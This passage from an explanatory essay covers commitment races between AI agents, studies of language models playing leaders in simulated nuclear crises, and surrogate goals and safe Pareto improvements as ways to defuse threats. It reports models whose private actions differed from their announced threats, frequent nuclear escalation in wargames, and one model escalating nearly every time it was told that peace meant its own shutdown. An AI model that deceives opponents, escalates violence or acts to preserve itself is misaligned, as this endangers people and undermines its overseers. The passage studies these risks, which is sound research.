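One objection is that agents this clever would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that both would benefit from learning more before committing, but each has a motive to commit before the other does, when it knows less. Another objection is that people seldom get into such fights. Kokotajlo answers that reputation restrains people, and may restrain AI systems less if they are harder to retaliate against or don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. This is a reason to investigate the problem, though Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain that it is a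 big one.

The agents might avoid disaster by committing more cautiously. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued that an agent could escape the pressure by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that agents whose commitments overlap a little can keep the overlap from escalating. For example, A and B could each have added a clause that cuts both demands equally if they exceed the total by less than 20. A would then get 41.5 and B 58.5. But both agents would have had to think of compatible clauses before they met.

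### Which human restraints an agent would have

An agent that weighs consequences and is not bound to its threats would have the simplest reason people have for backing down, which is that punishing a refusal could only add to its losses. It might back down more readily than a politician, since it has no voters to face. But the same ability to weigh consequences gives it a reason to bind itself beforehand. An agent that follows a fixed instruction never recalculates, so its designers would have to give it permission to reconsider. They could let it do so only in response to new information, such as the discovery that the Soviet fighters had never been on their way to Nicaragua, and not because of a refusal alone.

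A single agent has no dissenters. Laird could argue against bombing North Vietnam because he had his own staff, his own information and a different idea of how to end the war. Designers could require a second system to approve any punishment, but a copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so to be useful the second system would need different training or a different objective.

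Allies can pressure an agent only if it can receive their messages and has a reason to act on them. The Saudis could telephone Trump, who needed their cooperation. Allies can't ask a program to wait if it stops accepting messages once it has made a threat, and an agent that depends on nobody has little reason to agree. An agent's designers could let named outsiders extend a deadline, but the target would then have a reason to lobby those outsiders instead of complying.

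Training may give a language model something like revulsion at carrying out a threat. Developers reward models for answers that human raters consider helpful and harmless, and a model trained this way may decline to inflict a punishment even when inflicting it would serve its assigned goal. The model doesn't have to feel anything to refuse. But an owner who wants believable threats has a motive to train a model without such scruples, and retraining a model is much easier than changing a leader's conscience.

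People who supervise an agent could provide all of these restraints, at least while they can still stop it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but that chatbots already advise human strategists.

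That advice could weaken the people who are supposed to provide restraint. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems may amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. An owner who cares most about credibility also has a reason to take the decision away from people.

### What language models did in simulated crises

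To test whether trained values restrain language models, researchers have had them play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between three models. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The action could differ from the announcement, and the opponent could compare the two afterwards.

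| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the model crossed the threshold for nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Actions close to the announcement | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Actions clearly milder than announced | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Actions clearly harsher than announced | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |

At least one side crossed the nuclear threshold in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's threshold also counts threats to destroy cities, which rank above a battlefield strike, so this figure may overstate actual nuclear use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

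All three models sometimes dropped their threats, each doing less than it had announced in at least a tenth of its actions. GPT-5.2 did this most conspicuously. It made 241 of the 285 explicit conditional threats that Payne counted, and consistently failed to back them with matching action. In one game it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional attack. On the next turn it announced several nuclear strikes and ordered them. Its opponent, Gemini, had learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats because of the earlier gaps between its words and actions, and wrongly predicted another conventional move.

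However, no model made a concession. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, even if only symbolically, and the models chose none of them in about 650 actions. Their mildest action, taken 45 times, was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions. The models could abandon a threat without yielding what was in dispute, as Nixon did in 1969.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this stubbornness, because they gave the players little reason to concede. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. In some scenarios, the players were also told that they would lose their allies if they backed down.

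GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Unlike the deadline in an ultimatum, these deadlines ended the game and gave victory to the side with more territory, so a player that was behind could no longer wait. Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Even then it tried to confine its strikes to military targets. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training was the cause.

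In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models into simulated conflicts. All five also escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and got much more cautious answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 responses. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A government that followed such advice would make many threats that the model would seldom recommend carrying out.

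GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the contrast. It arises partly because Payne's percentages are for whole games, which contain many decisions. Of the roughly 650 actions in those games, 28 (about 4 per cent) crossed the nuclear threshold and were followed by another turn. The share would be at most 11 per cent if both players had also crossed it on the last turn of every game. The rest of the difference may come from the formats. A single question does not put a model through a long losing struggle, and Jensen and colleagues did not offer options such as conditional negotiation. The answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. Asked the same crisis question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

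The goals researchers give models may matter more than the models' tendencies. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used those weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games explains their results.

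*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) tested whether more recent models back down when doing so hurts them. Each model read about a minor naval incident and was told that choosing a peaceful response would lead to its permanent shutdown, which plays the role of *b* in the numerical game. Claude, GPT and Mistral always chose peace anyway, Kimi did so in all but two of 120 trials, and Grok escalated in 299 of 300. A blog experiment with one short scenario is weak evidence, but the contrast between Grok and the other models suggests that developers can't assume an agent will ignore its own losses from retreating.

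Nobody dies in these games, and the models may recognise that. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable objection to nuclear strikes, and launching one in a game doesn't reliably show what the model would advise in a real war. The games can reveal conditions under which a model escalates, but not how often it would do so outside them. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, recommends using wargames to find failures and warns against treating a good result as proof that a system is safe.

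### Making the punishment harmless

If an agent may be unable to withdraw a threat, another approach is to change what it does when the target refuses. Tobias Baumann described one way in his 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which researchers still cite (for example, in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, 2025). The target's owner gives the target a surrogate goal, making it care about something worthless as much as it cares about the real harm.

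In the numerical game, punishment lowers the target's payoff by 20. Suppose the target's agent treats the deletion of a certain useless file as a loss of 20. A threatener can now threaten to delete the file, and the agent will comply or refuse just as it would have with the original threat. If it refuses, the threatener deletes the file and the owner loses nothing. The threatener has a reason to make this threat instead if deleting the file lowers its own payoff slightly less than inflicting the original punishment would.

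In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Before playing, the two players commit to a replacement game in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve" and then acts according to what both have written.

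| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra payoff comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it more, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of its 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots. They collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

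Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem. In one equilibrium of the original game, each dares one time in six and gets 2.67 on average. If they do the same in the replacement game, each gets 3.83 on average. A player that was sure of winning by daring can still expect 5, so it loses no bargaining power by agreeing to the replacement game.

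The guarantee depends on the players behaving the same way in both games. If a milder collision made them reckless, and each dared half the time, they would average 2.5, less than they got in the original game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that players behave the same way in games with the same structure. This assumption is reasonable for agents that respond only to the payoffs, but people and language models may also respond to how a choice is described.

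The players also have to commit jointly before the conflict begins, and some games have no safe Pareto improvement. Without the option to concede, this game of chicken would have none, even if the players could pay each other, because three of its four outcomes already give them the highest possible combined payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements become possible if outsiders bet on the result, in almost any game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

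Agents in a program game could build the improvement into their code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this "renegotiation". The programs first work out what they would do by default, and if that outcome is wasteful, they switch to one that is better for both agents. Agents A and B could have avoided their war this way, but only if both had written compatible programs before meeting.

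A surrogate goal means that refusal no longer hurts the owner, who then has a reason to secretly tell its agent to refuse more often. A threatener that suspects this will insist on the original punishment, and so will one that wants the target to suffer. Harmless punishments could also encourage more threats. If 90 per cent of targets comply, each threat lowers the average target's payoff by 9.2 with the original punishment and by 7.2 with the surrogate, so targets would be worse off if threats became more than about 28 per cent more common. For the atrocity, with 99 per cent compliance, the average loss falls from about 208 to 8, so threats would have to become 26 times as common to cancel the benefit.
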